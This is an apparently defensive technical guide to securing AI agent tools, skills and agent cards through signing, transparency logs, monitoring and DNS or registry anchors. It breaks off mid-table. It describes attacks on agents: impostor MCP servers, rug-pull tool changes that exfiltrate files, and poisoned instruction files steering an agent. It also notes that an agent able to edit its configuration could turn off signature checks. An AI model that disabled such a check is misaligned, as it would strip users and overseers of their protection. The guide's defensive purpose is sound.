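A digest also doesn't identify the author. jkelly-dev1 set up a second server that used an approved server's name and offered an identical tool definition. A client that stored approvals under the name the server gave accepted the impostor because every byte matched. Storing approvals under the command that starts the server prevented this, but that command comes from the user's configuration and doesn't show who wrote the tool.

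A developer also can't confirm that the skill is genuine by comparing digests with a colleague. If an attacker replaced the PDF-form skill on the marketplace before either of them downloaded it, both will compute the same digest from the malicious copy.

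## Sign the content and make the key findable

A signature can reveal that an attacker replaced the PDF-form skill before the developer first downloaded it, because the attacker doesn't have the author's private key. The developer still has to know which public key is the author's, since a signature made with the attacker's key is also mathematically valid. In most designs for agent systems, either the publisher keeps one key for years and clients remember it, or a signing service certifies a new key for each signature.

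### A long-lived key that clients remember

ThirdKeyAI's *SchemaPin* is an open-source protocol for signing tool definitions. A publisher uses it as follows:

1. Generate a key pair for ECDSA, a signature algorithm that uses elliptic curves. SchemaPin uses the curve P-256.
2. Put the public key in a file at a fixed address on the publisher's website, /.well-known/schemapin.json, along with a list of any revoked keys.
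3. Convert each tool definition to a canonical form, hash it with SHA-256 and sign the hash.

The client fetches the definition and its signature, gets the public key from the website, checks that the key isn't on the revoked list, and verifies the signature. If both checks pass, it stores the key, either automatically or after asking the user, a practice known as trust on first use. From then on the client uses the stored key and asks the user before trusting a different one.

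The client must know the publisher's domain beforehand, and it should get the domain from the user or from reviewed configuration. If it took it from the tool definition, a look-alike publisher could name its own domain and pass every check.

A client is most vulnerable at first contact, when anyone who controls the website can supply their own key and the client will store it. Taking over the website later achieves less, because clients that already hold the real key will prompt for a decision about the new one. New clients are still exposed, and new tools may be too. In the sample code of ThirdKeyAI's *SchemaPin Go Implementation* (2026), the client looks up stored keys by tool, so a new tool may count as a first use even if the client already has a key for the same domain.

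Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything as the publisher, and clients that remember the key will accept the signature without a prompt. The publisher can add the key to the revoked list, but a thief who also controls the web host can remove it. The Go version has an optional expiry date for signatures on skill folders, but an expired signature only triggers a warning, and the thief can make new signatures.

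To rotate the key, the publisher replaces it on the website, and each client that remembers the old key asks its user what to do. Users see the same question whether the publisher or an attacker changed the key. A protocol can avoid many of these prompts by having the publisher sign the new key with the old key, if nobody has stolen the old key.

ThirdKeyAI's main example is a rug pull in which a popular file manager gains a function that copies sensitive files to an attacker's server. Signature verification fails, and the client alerts the user. Verification catches the change if the attacker doesn't have the signing key. If the publisher or someone who stole the key signs the changed definition, the signature is valid. The client stores only the key, so to detect such a change it also needs the digest of the definition that the user approved.

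### A short-lived key for a login or workflow

Sigstore is designed so that publishers have no long-lived key to lose. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) goes through the procedure for an agent card:

1. An automated workflow on GitHub gets a token from GitHub, which is a signed statement of which workflow is running.
2. The workflow creates a key pair and sends the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity.
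3. The workflow signs the card.
4. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and certificate.
5. The workflow discards the private key.

A person can do the same with an email login. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, so it has usually expired by the time anyone checks the signature. The verifier also needs evidence, from the log or a timestamping service, that the signer signed within those ten minutes.

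Beforehand, the verifier must have Sigstore's root certificates and keys, which client software downloads and updates. It must also know whose identity to expect.

An attacker gains little by stealing the signing key, so the login or the workflow is a better target. An attacker who steals an unexpired token can get a certificate in the workflow's name, and one who can edit the workflow can get a certificate each time it runs.

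In November 2026, the security company Chainguard found a flaw that removed the ten-minute limit. Sigstore also accepts Ed25519, another elliptic-curve algorithm, in which a signature consists of a curve point R and a number s. The verifier checks that

s·B = R + h·A

where B is a fixed point, A is the public key, and h is a hash of R, A and the message. Sigstore accepted the curve's zero point as a public key. If A is zero, so is h·A, and the message no longer affects the result. A signature with R and s both zero then passes for every message.

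An attacker with one stolen token could get a certificate for this key and a timestamp for this signature. Because the signature was the same for every file, the old timestamp would also work for new files, so the attacker could keep signing forever. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, Sigstore's maintainers fixed the Go, Rust and Python code on 22 November, the day they received the report. Anyone who verifies Sigstore signatures should use a release that includes the fix.

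Sigstore publishers have no key of their own to rotate. But renaming the repository or moving the release to another workflow changes the identity in the certificate, so verifiers must update the identity they expect.

| | SchemaPin | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must know | The publisher's domain | Sigstore's root keys and the expected identity |
| What theft yields | With the private key, signatures in the publisher's name until clients learn that the key is revoked | With the private key, a few minutes of signing; with the login or workflow, new certificates until the publisher regains control |
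| How keys change | The publisher posts a new key and clients ask their users | Every signature gets a new key |
| Who else could impersonate the publisher | The web host, to clients that don't have the key yet | The certificate authority or the login provider |

Sigstore suits a team that already releases through GitHub, since Red Hat found that signing added only one step to the workflow. SchemaPin may suit a publisher who has a website but no automated releases, as long as they can keep a key safe for years.

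### Name the expected identity

Anyone with a suitable login can get a Sigstore certificate. An attacker can therefore sign a malicious skill under their own name, and the signature will be valid. A client that requires only "a valid signature" accepts anyone's. It needs a rule for each item, along these lines:

```yaml
pdf-form:
  issuer: https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com
  repository: formtools/pdf-form
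  repository_id: 48151623
  workflow: .github/workflows/release.yml
  branch: main
```

The issuer is the service that vouched for the login, in this case GitHub's workflow system. The rule must specify the issuer because another service could give the same name to someone else.

The rule should include the repository's numeric ID because names can change hands. npm's trusted publishing lets a particular GitHub workflow release packages without a stored password, and npm had tied this permission to the repository's name. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that anyone who claimed an abandoned repository name could publish to the packages still linked to it. GitHub says it has shipped fixes.

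Wildcards can also make a rule too broad. Assay's *ADR-011* (2026), a design for signing MCP tools, has a sample policy that accepts the main branch of any repository in an organisation. Any employee who can create a repository there could then sign tools for the whole company.

The sample code in the same design has a more serious problem. It checks the policy against an identity written in a field next to the signature, but the signature doesn't cover that field and the code never compares it with the certificate. An attacker could sign with their own certificate, type a trusted name into the field, and pass. A verifier should always read the identity from the certificate. Assay had not released this part of the design when it last updated the document, in February 2026, so the finished code may differ.

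The same rule applies to long-lived keys. The agent software Bernstein requires a signed manifest for each MCP server and keeps a list of trusted publishers. It refuses a manifest from an unlisted publisher "even if the math is correct", according to its *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan*. The signed data also includes a label for its purpose, so an attacker can't reuse a signature that the publisher made for something else.

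Bernstein's signature covers the server's code only through an optional digest in the manifest. If a publisher leaves out the digest, an attacker can replace the code without invalidating the signature.

The signer's expected identity has to come from somewhere other than the signed content. If the PDF-form skill's own folder named its signer, an attacker who replaced the folder could change the name too. The developer could copy the identity from the project's website, get it from a colleague who has checked it, or look it up in a registry or DNS record.

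### What a build attestation adds

Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a build provenance attestation usually names the source repository, the commit and the workflow that built the package.

This is especially useful for skills because most of them don't need to be compiled. If the attestation for version 1.2.0 of the PDF-form skill identifies a commit, a verifier can fetch that commit, compute the folder's digest and compare it with the release. A mismatch would suggest that someone added text after review. This comparison is much harder with compiled software because two builds of the same source often differ.

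Attestations also help after an attack. In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package. Nesbitt recounts that the first malicious releases came from the project's own workflow and had valid attestations, whereas a later batch, uploaded with a leaked token, had none. Investigators could therefore tell how each release had been uploaded. A client configured to expect an attestation could have refused the later batch, but not the first.

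Package registries already offer signing to publishers of local MCP servers. Since July 2025, npm has generated build provenance by default for releases that use trusted publishing, although it supports provenance only for builds on GitHub and GitLab. PyPI's standard publishing tool also creates attestations by default. These record which trusted publisher uploaded the file and do not replace build provenance, so a verifier may not find the commit the file was built from.

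An attestation is only as reliable as the system that produced it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that a valid signature does not show that the signed claims are true, or that the signer included every relevant fact. They add that a commit doesn't show which AI agent wrote it, what the agent had read, or whether a person checked the result. They propose a signed record that links each commit to the agent sessions behind it. This record could help investigators if a poisoned instruction file caused an agent to edit a skill, but the paper presents it only as a design.

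### Signing agent content so far

Red Hat has applied Sigstore to agent cards in Rossoctl, an open-source program that manages agents on Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. Rossoctl already verified the identity of each running agent, but it didn't check where the agent's card came from. An attacker could therefore edit the stored card undetected and redirect other agents' requests to themselves.

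With the new check, Rossoctl reads the signed card, converts it to RFC 8785 form, and verifies the signature. It then compares the signer with the expected repository and workflow, confirms that the log has an entry, and displays the source commit. Administrators can start in audit mode, which reports failures but blocks nothing. Once they turn on enforcement, a card whose signature fails never becomes active.

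Rossoctl still accepts cards with no signature, even under enforcement, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An attacker who can replace a card can therefore leave the signature out. Administrators could close this gap by listing agents whose cards must be signed, or by rejecting unsigned cards from any agent that previously had a signed one. Red Hat notes that the work is not part of a supported product.

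ETDI, the June 2025 proposal from Bhatt and colleagues, combines signatures with stored digests. A publisher signs the whole tool definition, including a version number, and must issue a new signed version for any change. The client verifies the signature and then compares the definition with the one the user approved:

- If the tool is new, or has a higher version number, the client asks for approval.
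- If the version is the same but the digest differs, the client logs possible tampering and asks for approval again.
- If the version is older, the client follows a local policy, which may be to allow, warn or block.

This catches a rug pull that SchemaPin would miss, in which the publisher changes the definition and signs it with the usual key. But if the content changes and the version number doesn't, it would be safer to refuse the tool than to prompt the user, because the publisher has broken ETDI's rule. A user in the middle of a task may also approve the change without reading the prompt.

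Clients should also block older versions unless the user asks for one. An old release keeps its valid signature even after someone finds a security hole in it, so an attacker can offer it again. A signed version number lets the client detect that the release is old.

Bhatt and colleagues published demonstration code but leave open how clients get the publisher's key. They suggest shipping keys with the client, running a trusted key registry, or using certificates.

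| System | What the publisher signs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SchemaPin | Tool definitions and skill folders | Released in Python, JavaScript and Go; signature expiry was in alpha in May 2026 |
| Bernstein | MCP server manifests | Documented as working with Ed25519 keys; Sigstore deferred |
| Assay | A tool's name, description and input schema | Signing with a local key delivered; Sigstore pending as of February 2026 |
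| Rossoctl | Agent cards | Working open-source code, outside Red Hat's supported products |
| ETDI | Tool definitions | Proposal with demonstration code |
| SkillFortify | Nothing yet | Signing put off to a second version |

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* describes SkillFortify, a system whose lockfile already has fields for attestations. The paper also notes that OpenClaw's marketplace does not require publishers to sign their skills. The documentation for these systems doesn't give the number of tools or skills that publishers have signed, so it is hard to judge how widely these systems are used.

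Even if a client supports signatures, users may have turned the check off. Bernstein is strict by default in new installations but only warns at first in existing ones. Users can also allow unsigned servers with one line in Bernstein's configuration file, so an agent that can edit this file could also disable the check.

### Choose an algorithm and prepare to replace it

SchemaPin and Assay use ECDSA with the P-256 curve, which is also Sigstore's default. Bernstein uses Ed25519. Both algorithms are secure only if nobody can feasibly work out a private key from its public key.

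On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. The companies did not name the affected algorithms in the statement, so readers cannot tell from it whether ECDSA and Ed25519 are among them.

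Others have looked for clues in an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published three days earlier. It asks operators of sensitive government systems to look for certain algorithms, including Ed25519's family and every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and the curve Ed25519 uses, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

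Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. That makes the advisory's wording weak evidence. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, was briefed on the discovery and gives a more direct hint. In a post quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he advises people to assume that the discovery concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Publishers should therefore prepare for ECDSA and Ed25519 to fail, even though nobody has shown publicly that they have.

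If an attack on these curves became practical, an attacker could take a publisher's public key from its website, compute the private key, and forge signatures. Clients that had saved the public key would accept them. With Sigstore, the attacker could forge certificates for any identity. Saved SHA-256 digests would still reveal changes, because they don't rely on elliptic curves. According to Sigstore, the same is true of the hash structure of its log, but not of the signatures on the log.

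#### Post-quantum signatures

NIST has standardised two suitable replacements. ML-DSA is the general-purpose choice, and the NSA recommends it. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions and is slower. Denis chose SLH-DSA for the new version of Minisign, a file-signing tool, partly because its public keys are only 32 bytes long (*Minisign 2 is here*, 2026). Denis considers the extra time negligible for software updates, and the same should hold for skills.

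ML-DSA's keys and signatures are much larger than ECDSA's, as these figures from Conner (2026), in *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, show:

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 65 bytes | 70–72 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |

A signature adds a few kilobytes, which hardly matters for a skill folder. In a tool definition, the signature could be ten times as long as the text it protects, so clients should remove it before passing the definition to the model.

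Some publishers can already switch to post-quantum signatures. Minisign 2 came out on 4 December, and the package tool Determinate Nix supports them (Christensen, 2026, *Determinate Systems is moving to post-quantum cryptography*). The May version of SchemaPin's key generator for Go offered only ECDSA, so its users need a new release or a second signing tool.

Sigstore will take longer because its certificate authority and log sign things too. Sigstore (2025) planned to let users sign with post-quantum keys first and to convert its own services later. In May 2026 Conner compared three ways to convert the services:

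- Add post-quantum signatures to the log only. This is the smallest change, but an attacker could still forge certificates, and the log would only help to detect it.
- Put a second signature in every certificate. Old clients would keep working, but the data needed to verify one release would grow from about 6.5 to 43.6 kilobytes.
- Issue certificates in batches that share one signature. This needs only about 15.1 kilobytes, but every client would need an update.

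Conner's slides left the choice and the timetable open. In a later talk, *Simplicity through Transparency*, Blauzvern, a Sigstore maintainer, presents a design that makes the log central and greatly reduces the data each verifier needs.

Where post-quantum signatures aren't available yet, Valsorda suggests P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes changes that let users choose P-384 and some other algorithms. The verifier must set its own policy on which algorithms to accept, because some older web login systems let the signed data specify its algorithm, and attackers skipped the signature check by writing "none".

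#### Re-signing existing content

A publisher or team can start preparing now:

1. Add the signature algorithm and key to each row of the inventory.
2. Save the exact bytes and SHA-256 digest of every release still in use, and compare against them before re-signing. A publisher who re-signs anything with a valid old signature could end up approving a forgery.
3. Publish the new public key soon, signed with the old one. Once an attack is practical, anyone could use the old key to vouch for a false replacement.
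4. Publish both signatures for a while. Denis recommends separate file names for the new keys and signatures, which also lets old clients keep working.
5. Update clients so that they require the new signature, and then remove the old key from them.

The last step is easy to put off because everything seems to work without it. But Hurst warns that clients that trust a new root remain exposed until they stop trusting the old one. A client that accepts either signature is only as secure as the weaker algorithm.

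## Record releases in a transparency log and watch it

Suppose a thief steals the signing key for the PDF-form skill and sends a malicious version 1.2.1 to one customer. The signature is valid and the publisher never sees that copy, so nobody suspects a theft. A transparency log makes the attack harder to hide. The publisher records every release in a public log, and clients reject any release without proof that it was logged. To get the malicious version accepted, the thief must log it, where the publisher can find it.

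A transparency log must let a client confirm one entry without downloading the whole log, and let anyone detect a later edit. Most logs use a Merkle tree for both.

### A tree of four releases

A Merkle tree arranges digests in pairs. Suppose a log has four entries, one for each release of the skill, and each entry holds the version number, the folder digest and the publisher's signature:

```text
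                root = H(h12 + h34)
               /                   \
      h12 = H(h1 + h2)      h34 = H(h3 + h4)
        /         \            /         \
      h1           h2        h3           h4
      |            |         |            |
    1.0.0        1.1.0     1.2.0        1.3.0
```

H is SHA-256, and the plus sign joins two values. The log hashes each entry to get the leaf hashes, h1 to h4. It then hashes each pair of leaves to get a parent hash, and hashes the two parents to get the root. Changing one character of release 1.1.0 changes h2, its parent h12 and the root.

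To prove that the log includes the third release, 1.2.0, the operator sends the client two hashes, h4 and h12. The client then does the following:

1. Hash its own copy of the entry to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 and compare the result with the root.

This is an inclusion proof. To fake one, the operator would have to find a different entry that leads to the same root, which is infeasible with SHA-256.

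Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below, so a proof for a log with n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes (the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded up). That is 2 hashes for four entries, 20 for a million, and 30 for a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, the last two proofs take 640 and 960 bytes. With a simple version chain, a client that has only the newest digest would have to fetch every record back to the release it wants to check.

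In practice, the log also adds a prefix before hashing to distinguish entries from pairs of hashes. RFC 9162, the standard for certificate logs, puts the byte 0x00 before each entry and 0x01 before each pair of hashes. Without these bytes, an attacker could present h1 and h2 joined together as an entry, and h34 would be a valid proof for it.

### Show that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows only that a particular entry is in the log. An operator could delete an embarrassing release, compute a new root, and still provide valid inclusion proofs for the remaining entries. Clients can detect the deletion by requiring a valid consistency proof between the old root and the new one.

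Suppose a user saved the root, H(h12 + h3), when the log had three releases. After the publisher adds 1.3.0, the operator sends the user h12, h3 and h4. The user computes H(h12 + h3), which should equal the saved root, and H(h12 + H(h3 + h4)), which should equal the new root. If both match, the first three releases are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had replaced 1.1.0, h12 would be different, and no set of hashes would fit both roots.

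The user also needs to know that a root came from the log, so the operator signs a checkpoint at regular intervals containing the number of entries and the root. Two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots prove to anyone that the operator cheated or lost control of its key. If the numbers of entries differ, cheating is harder to prove, because an operator without a consistency proof can blame an outage. A client should limit how long it waits for the proof.

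### Two histories and independent witnesses

These checks compare a log only with its own past, so a dishonest operator could show the publisher a tree that ends with 1.3.0 and show one customer a tree that also contains a malicious 1.3.1. Both trees would have correctly signed checkpoints and valid proofs, so neither the publisher nor the customer could detect this attack, called a split view, without comparing checkpoints with someone else.

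To avoid detection, the attacker has to keep showing the customer the false tree. Once the customer's client has saved a checkpoint from that tree, no later checkpoint from the real tree will be consistent with it. A client that doesn't save checkpoints would miss a switch back to the real tree.

Users rarely compare checkpoints themselves, so independent witnesses can do it for them. A witness is an organisation that saves the latest checkpoint it has seen from the log. The operator sends the witness each new checkpoint, along with a consistency proof from the saved one. If the proof is correct, the witness adds its signature to the new checkpoint and saves it. Clients accept only checkpoints that enough witnesses have signed. An honest witness never signs two conflicting histories, so the operator would need different witnesses to sign each one.

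Requiring more witness signatures makes a split view harder to create. If clients require signatures from k of n witnesses, any two groups of k witnesses have at least 2k − n members in common, and a split view requires all of those members to sign both histories. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness can be enough. Requiring four signatures raises this to three dishonest witnesses, but clients then cannot accept new checkpoints while two witnesses are offline.

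These numbers hold only if different organisations run the witnesses. If one company runs all five, an attacker who takes over that company controls them all. The client also needs the witnesses' public keys in advance, from a source that the log operator doesn't control.

Witnesses receive only hashes and signatures, so they take few resources to run but can't evaluate the contents of the entries. They will sign a checkpoint even if it covers a malicious skill.

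### ANS v2, a log for agents

Sigstore already runs a general log for signatures, but agents also have identities, versions and metadata that change. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, propose a log designed for these. A registration authority acts as a notary between the company that runs an agent and the log. For a customer support agent, registration works as follows:

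1. The company submits the agent's domain, a version number, at least one address for connecting to the agent, and a certificate request. It can also submit metadata that describes what the agent does.
2. The authority checks that the company controls the domain by asking it to place a particular value in the DNS or on its web server.
3. The authority obtains a certificate for the agent's versioned name, such as ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com. The domain also has an ordinary web certificate.
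4. If the company submitted metadata, the authority converts it to RFC 8785 form and hashes it.
5. The authority signs a record of the event and sends it to the log. The log checks this signature and adds the entry, which nobody can then change.
6. The log issues a receipt, and the authority gives the company its certificates and the text of some DNS records to publish.

The receipt follows SCITT, an IETF design for logs of supply-chain statements. It contains an inclusion proof and the log's signature over the root. The company can attach the receipt to the metadata file on its website, so clients can check it without contacting the log. This is faster and doesn't reveal to the log operator who is checking which agent.

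A receipt shows only that the log included the entry at some point. If the company revokes the agent a week later, the revocation is a separate entry and the old receipt remains valid. A client therefore needs to check the log for the agent's current status before an important action. The draft's full verification procedure includes this step.

The metadata digest is optional, and without it the log holds no fingerprint of the text that other agents will read. The draft's sample log entry omits the digest, although the sample registration request submits metadata. Implementers should check that their software records the digest.

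Companies must register a new version whenever they change an agent's software, but according to the project's design document, *Agent Name Service*, the version number is a label the company declares, with no cryptographic link to the running code. A company could change its agent's system prompt without changing the version number from 1.5.0. The log would still show which version the company had declared at the time, which could help in a dispute.

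#### Standing and newer versions

The April 2026 text by Courtney and colleagues is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and no IETF working group has adopted it. It expired on 15 October 2026, apparently without a successor at the IETF.

Development has moved to the Linux Foundation, which launched ANS as one of its projects on 10 November. The specification now consists of seven documents, which cover log auditing and integrity monitoring among other topics. According to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, they are still drafts under active development, but developers can already run the log and an offline verifier on their own machines. These documents are the place to start for anyone building on ANS, because details may have changed since April.

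ANS also has competitors. Hood's *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (2026) specifies another agent log, which uses the RFC 9162 tree and SCITT receipts. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes several rival proposals for finding and identifying agents through DNS. The IETF held a special session on the subject in July but had not formed a working group by September. Publishers who adopt any of these designs now may have to switch later, so they should keep their own copies of every logged entry and receipt.

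### When the authority and the log operator collude

In ANS, the authority and the log are supposed to limit each other. The log rejects events without a valid signature from an authority, and an authority can't alter entries once the log has them. Each entry names which of the authority's servers handled it, so if an attacker breaks into one, auditors can find everything that server registered.

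Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees don't hold if the authority and the log operator collude. One company may run both. An attacker who takes over that company could invent a registration for someone else's domain and log it without any independent check.

To remedy this, the draft suggests choosing an authority and a log from different operators, or posting the log's checkpoints to a public ledger that neither operator controls. Snitker's *HCS-27 Standard* defines a format for such posts on Hedera, a distributed ledger whose nodes agree on the order and time of messages. Each post contains the number of entries in the log, its current root, and the same two values from the previous post. Posts are limited to 1,024 bytes, so the entries and proofs stay with the log operator. A log might post every five minutes.

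Once a root is on the ledger, the operator can't backdate an entry or rewrite the history without contradicting that root. A client can detect a split view by checking whether its own root matches the one on the ledger. But this check is optional in Snitker's design, and a client that only verifies a receipt offline skips it. Clients also need to know which stream of posts to trust, because an operator could maintain two. Snitker advises auditors to pin one stream for each log.

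The ledger doesn't check consistency proofs either, so an operator could delete an entry and post the new root along with a correct copy of the previous root. To detect the deletion, an auditor has to request a consistency proof from the operator. *Agent Name Service* describes an alternative in which the auditor downloads the relevant hashes from the log and compares them without a ready-made proof. Somebody has to run one of these checks regularly, whereas a witness checks consistency before every signature.

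Neither a ledger nor a witness can verify that an entry is true. If a colluding authority registers support.example.com for an attacker, the ledger will preserve the root of a log that contains the forgery. That root may later be useful as evidence, but the company will discover the forgery only if someone looks for its domain in the log.

ANS's signatures are another weak point because they use ECDSA with the P-256 curve by default, which may be among the algorithms affected by the December announcement. As with Sigstore's log, a break would let attackers forge the signatures on checkpoints, but anyone with saved roots could still detect changes to old entries. The draft requires support for other algorithms, and log operators should plan to use that support.

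### Monitoring

Logging exposes a bad release but doesn't block it. If the thief signs the malicious version 1.2.1 with the stolen key and logs it, the release has a valid signature and a valid inclusion proof, so clients will install it. The publisher can discover the release from the log, but is unlikely to notice it unless someone is watching.

A monitor is a program that watches the log for a publisher. Before searching for the publisher's names, it should download every new entry, recompute the root, and compare the root with a checkpoint that witnesses have signed. A dishonest operator could leave out entries if the monitor asked only for those about one name, though that would be simpler. The ANS event feed has a similar weakness. Courtney and colleagues note that someone who compromises the feed can delay or suppress events, but not forge them.

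A small publisher could start with a plan like this one:

| What to watch | What raises an alarm | Who responds | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher's keys and workflow identities | An entry that matches no approved release | The maintainer on call | Within an hour, day or night |
| The names of its skills, servers and agents | An entry under the same name from another signer | The maintainer on call | Within an hour, day or night |
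| Its domains | A registration or revocation that nobody requested | The person who manages the DNS account | Within an hour, day or night |
| Similar names | A new entry that users could mistake for the publisher's | Any maintainer | The next working day |
| The log's history | A failed consistency proof or two conflicting checkpoints | The monitor's operator | Immediately, by telling clients to stop accepting new entries |
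| The log's activity | No new checkpoint for several intervals | The monitor's operator | The same day |

The response times are based on a judgement about how quickly harm can spread. Clients may install an update within minutes of its release. The backdoored Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace was available for about 11 hours, and a monitor that reports once a day could miss a window that long.

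If the release workflow writes the list of approved releases, an attacker who controls the workflow can add a malicious release to it, and the monitor will find a match. The Amazon Q release would have matched such a list, because AWS's own process produced it. It is safer for a maintainer to approve each release from an account that the workflow can't use. The maintainer should also review the changes, since an approval given out of habit wouldn't have stopped that release.

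A notice for every entry works well for a skill that changes once a month, because a maintainer will recognise a release that nobody on the team made. It works less well for an ANS agent, which needs a new registration after every software change. A team that deploys 20 times a day would soon ignore the notices, so its monitor should report only the entries that don't match an approval.

The person who receives an alarm must also have the authority to revoke a key or withdraw a release without waiting for a manager. Publishers can test all of this by logging a harmless release that nobody approved and timing the response.

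Users of a skill can run a monitor too, but they can't tell a planned release from an unplanned one. Before relying on a publisher's log entries, they should ask who receives the alarms. They can also have their clients wait a day before installing anything new, which gives the publisher time to react but also delays urgent security fixes.

#### What the ANS integrity monitor checks

ANS has its own monitor, which fetches an agent's live DNS records and metadata file and checks them against the log. In the draft's example, a DNS record that should point to the agent's metadata points to a file on a malicious site instead. The monitor distinguishes such a mismatch from an unreachable server, which it can try again later.

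The monitor publishes a signed finding but can't revoke anything itself. The authority may not act on a single monitor's report. When enough monitors agree, the authority repeats the check. If it confirms the mismatch, it logs a suppression event, and directories that follow the log stop listing the agent. Unlike revocation, suppression can be reversed, which limits the harm from a mistaken report.

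The draft's target for detecting a DNS change is 24 hours, so an agent that reads the altered metadata before detection gets no warning. The monitor also checks the domain's public registration data, so it can detect a transfer to a new owner. But an attacker who takes over only the DNS account doesn't change the listed owner. If they then register a new version through the authority, the monitor may find nothing wrong, because the live records match the log. The company's own monitor could catch this by comparing the log with what the company intended to release.

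### What a public log reveals

A public log keeps its entries indefinitely, and anyone can copy them. A company that logs the text of its system prompts therefore also publishes any customer names or internal rules they contain. It should log only a digest of each prompt and store the text privately. An auditor with permission to read a prompt can then compute its digest and compare it with the logged one.

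A plain digest doesn't hide text that others can guess. Suppose a company's prompts for its clients differ only in the client's name. Someone who knows the rest of the prompt could hash it with each of 1,000 likely names and see which digest appears in the log. To prevent this, the company can add 32 random bytes to the prompt before hashing it and give those bytes only to its auditors. It should choose new random bytes for each entry, because otherwise two entries with the same digest would reveal that the prompt hadn't changed.

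Even then, the rest of the entry can reveal sensitive information. An ANS entry includes the agent's domain, name and version, so a domain like merger-review.example.com could disclose an unannounced plan. Snitker points out that checkpoints also reveal how quickly a log grows and how often its operator publishes. If only one company uses the log, this shows roughly how often it releases something. A neutral name for the agent helps hide the company's plans, and a log shared by many publishers helps hide how often it releases.

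A company can also run a private log. *Agent Name Service* describes versions for a single organisation or a group of partners. Fewer people can check a private log for bad entries, and the same company often controls the authority, the log and the clients. The company can still ask outside witnesses to sign the log's checkpoints without revealing prompts or agent names, because the witnesses need only the hashes.

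## Publish anchors in DNS and package registries

The PDF-form skill's author can attach a signing key to a domain name in DNS, or release the skill through a registry that reserves a name for them. Both methods depend on control of a name, which is weaker evidence than it may seem.

### What control of a domain proves

Anyone can read a domain's TXT records, but adding one takes access to its DNS settings, so if example.com has a TXT record with a public key, someone with that access put it there. That person is usually the owner, but could be a former contractor whose login still works or someone who stole a login. The record doesn't show which company owns the domain or whether its skills are safe.

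It doesn't even show that the owner has the private key, since anyone can copy a public key into their own domain's records. To find out, a client can send the server a random value and ask for a signature on it. Nemethi (2026), in *What Makes a Trust Anchor External*, distinguishes this live proof from the other evidence a client may have:

| Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| TXT record | Someone who controls the domain's DNS published this key |
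| DNSSEC | Nobody altered the DNS answer on the way |
| HTTPS certificate | The client reached the host that the certificate names |
| Signature on a fresh random value | The server can use the matching private key |

Nemethi contributes to AID, a scheme that publishes an agent's address and key in a DNS TXT record, and so has a stake in the case for using DNS.

### Logging in to the MCP Registry

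The official MCP Registry uses DNS to decide who may publish under a name. Suppose the maker of the invoice tool owns example.com. According to Model Context Protocol, the login works like this:

1. The publisher generates a key pair. The default algorithm is Ed25519, and ECDSA with the P-384 curve is the alternative.
2. The publisher adds the public key to a TXT record at the domain's apex, which means on example.com itself and not on a name below it:

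```text
example.com.  IN TXT  "v=MCPv1; k=ed25519; p=<public key>"
```

3. The publisher runs the registry's command-line tool, which signs a timestamp with the private key.
4. The registry looks up the TXT record and verifies the signature. If it is valid, the publisher may release servers under names that start with com.example, the domain in reverse order.

The invoice server could then be named com.example/invoices. P-384 may be the better choice for now, because the NSA's December advisory exempted it but not Ed25519. The publisher can easily change the algorithm later, since this key signs only logins and there are no old releases to re-sign.

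A client that installs the server relies on the registry to have checked the TXT record at login and does not check it itself. An attacker who controlled the registry could therefore publish as com.example without changing the domain's DNS records.

#### The website and GitHub routes

Publishers who can't edit their DNS can put the same record in a file on the domain's website, at /.well-known/mcp-registry-auth. The login otherwise works the same way and also grants a name based on the domain. But anyone who controls the web host can log in by creating or replacing the file, even if the domain's owner uses the TXT record. The documentation describes no way for the owner to turn off the file method.

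With GitHub, the publisher opens a link, enters a code and gets a name such as io.github.alice/weather-server. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation may publish under its name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could have released a server under that name or overwritten an existing one.

Even owners can't currently use the interactive login for this, though. The login gets a type of token that can't read organisation memberships, so GitHub returns an empty list and the registry grants only the personal name. Owners can instead publish from a GitHub Actions workflow or supply a personal access token with permission to read memberships. Owners can still log in with a token that lacks this permission, but the registry won't grant the organisation's name or warn them. The token needs no access to repositories, and publishers shouldn't give it any. Organisations that publish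 from a workflow should also restrict who can edit it, as with Sigstore.

| Route | What the publisher proves | Name granted | Who else could log in |
|---|---|---|---|
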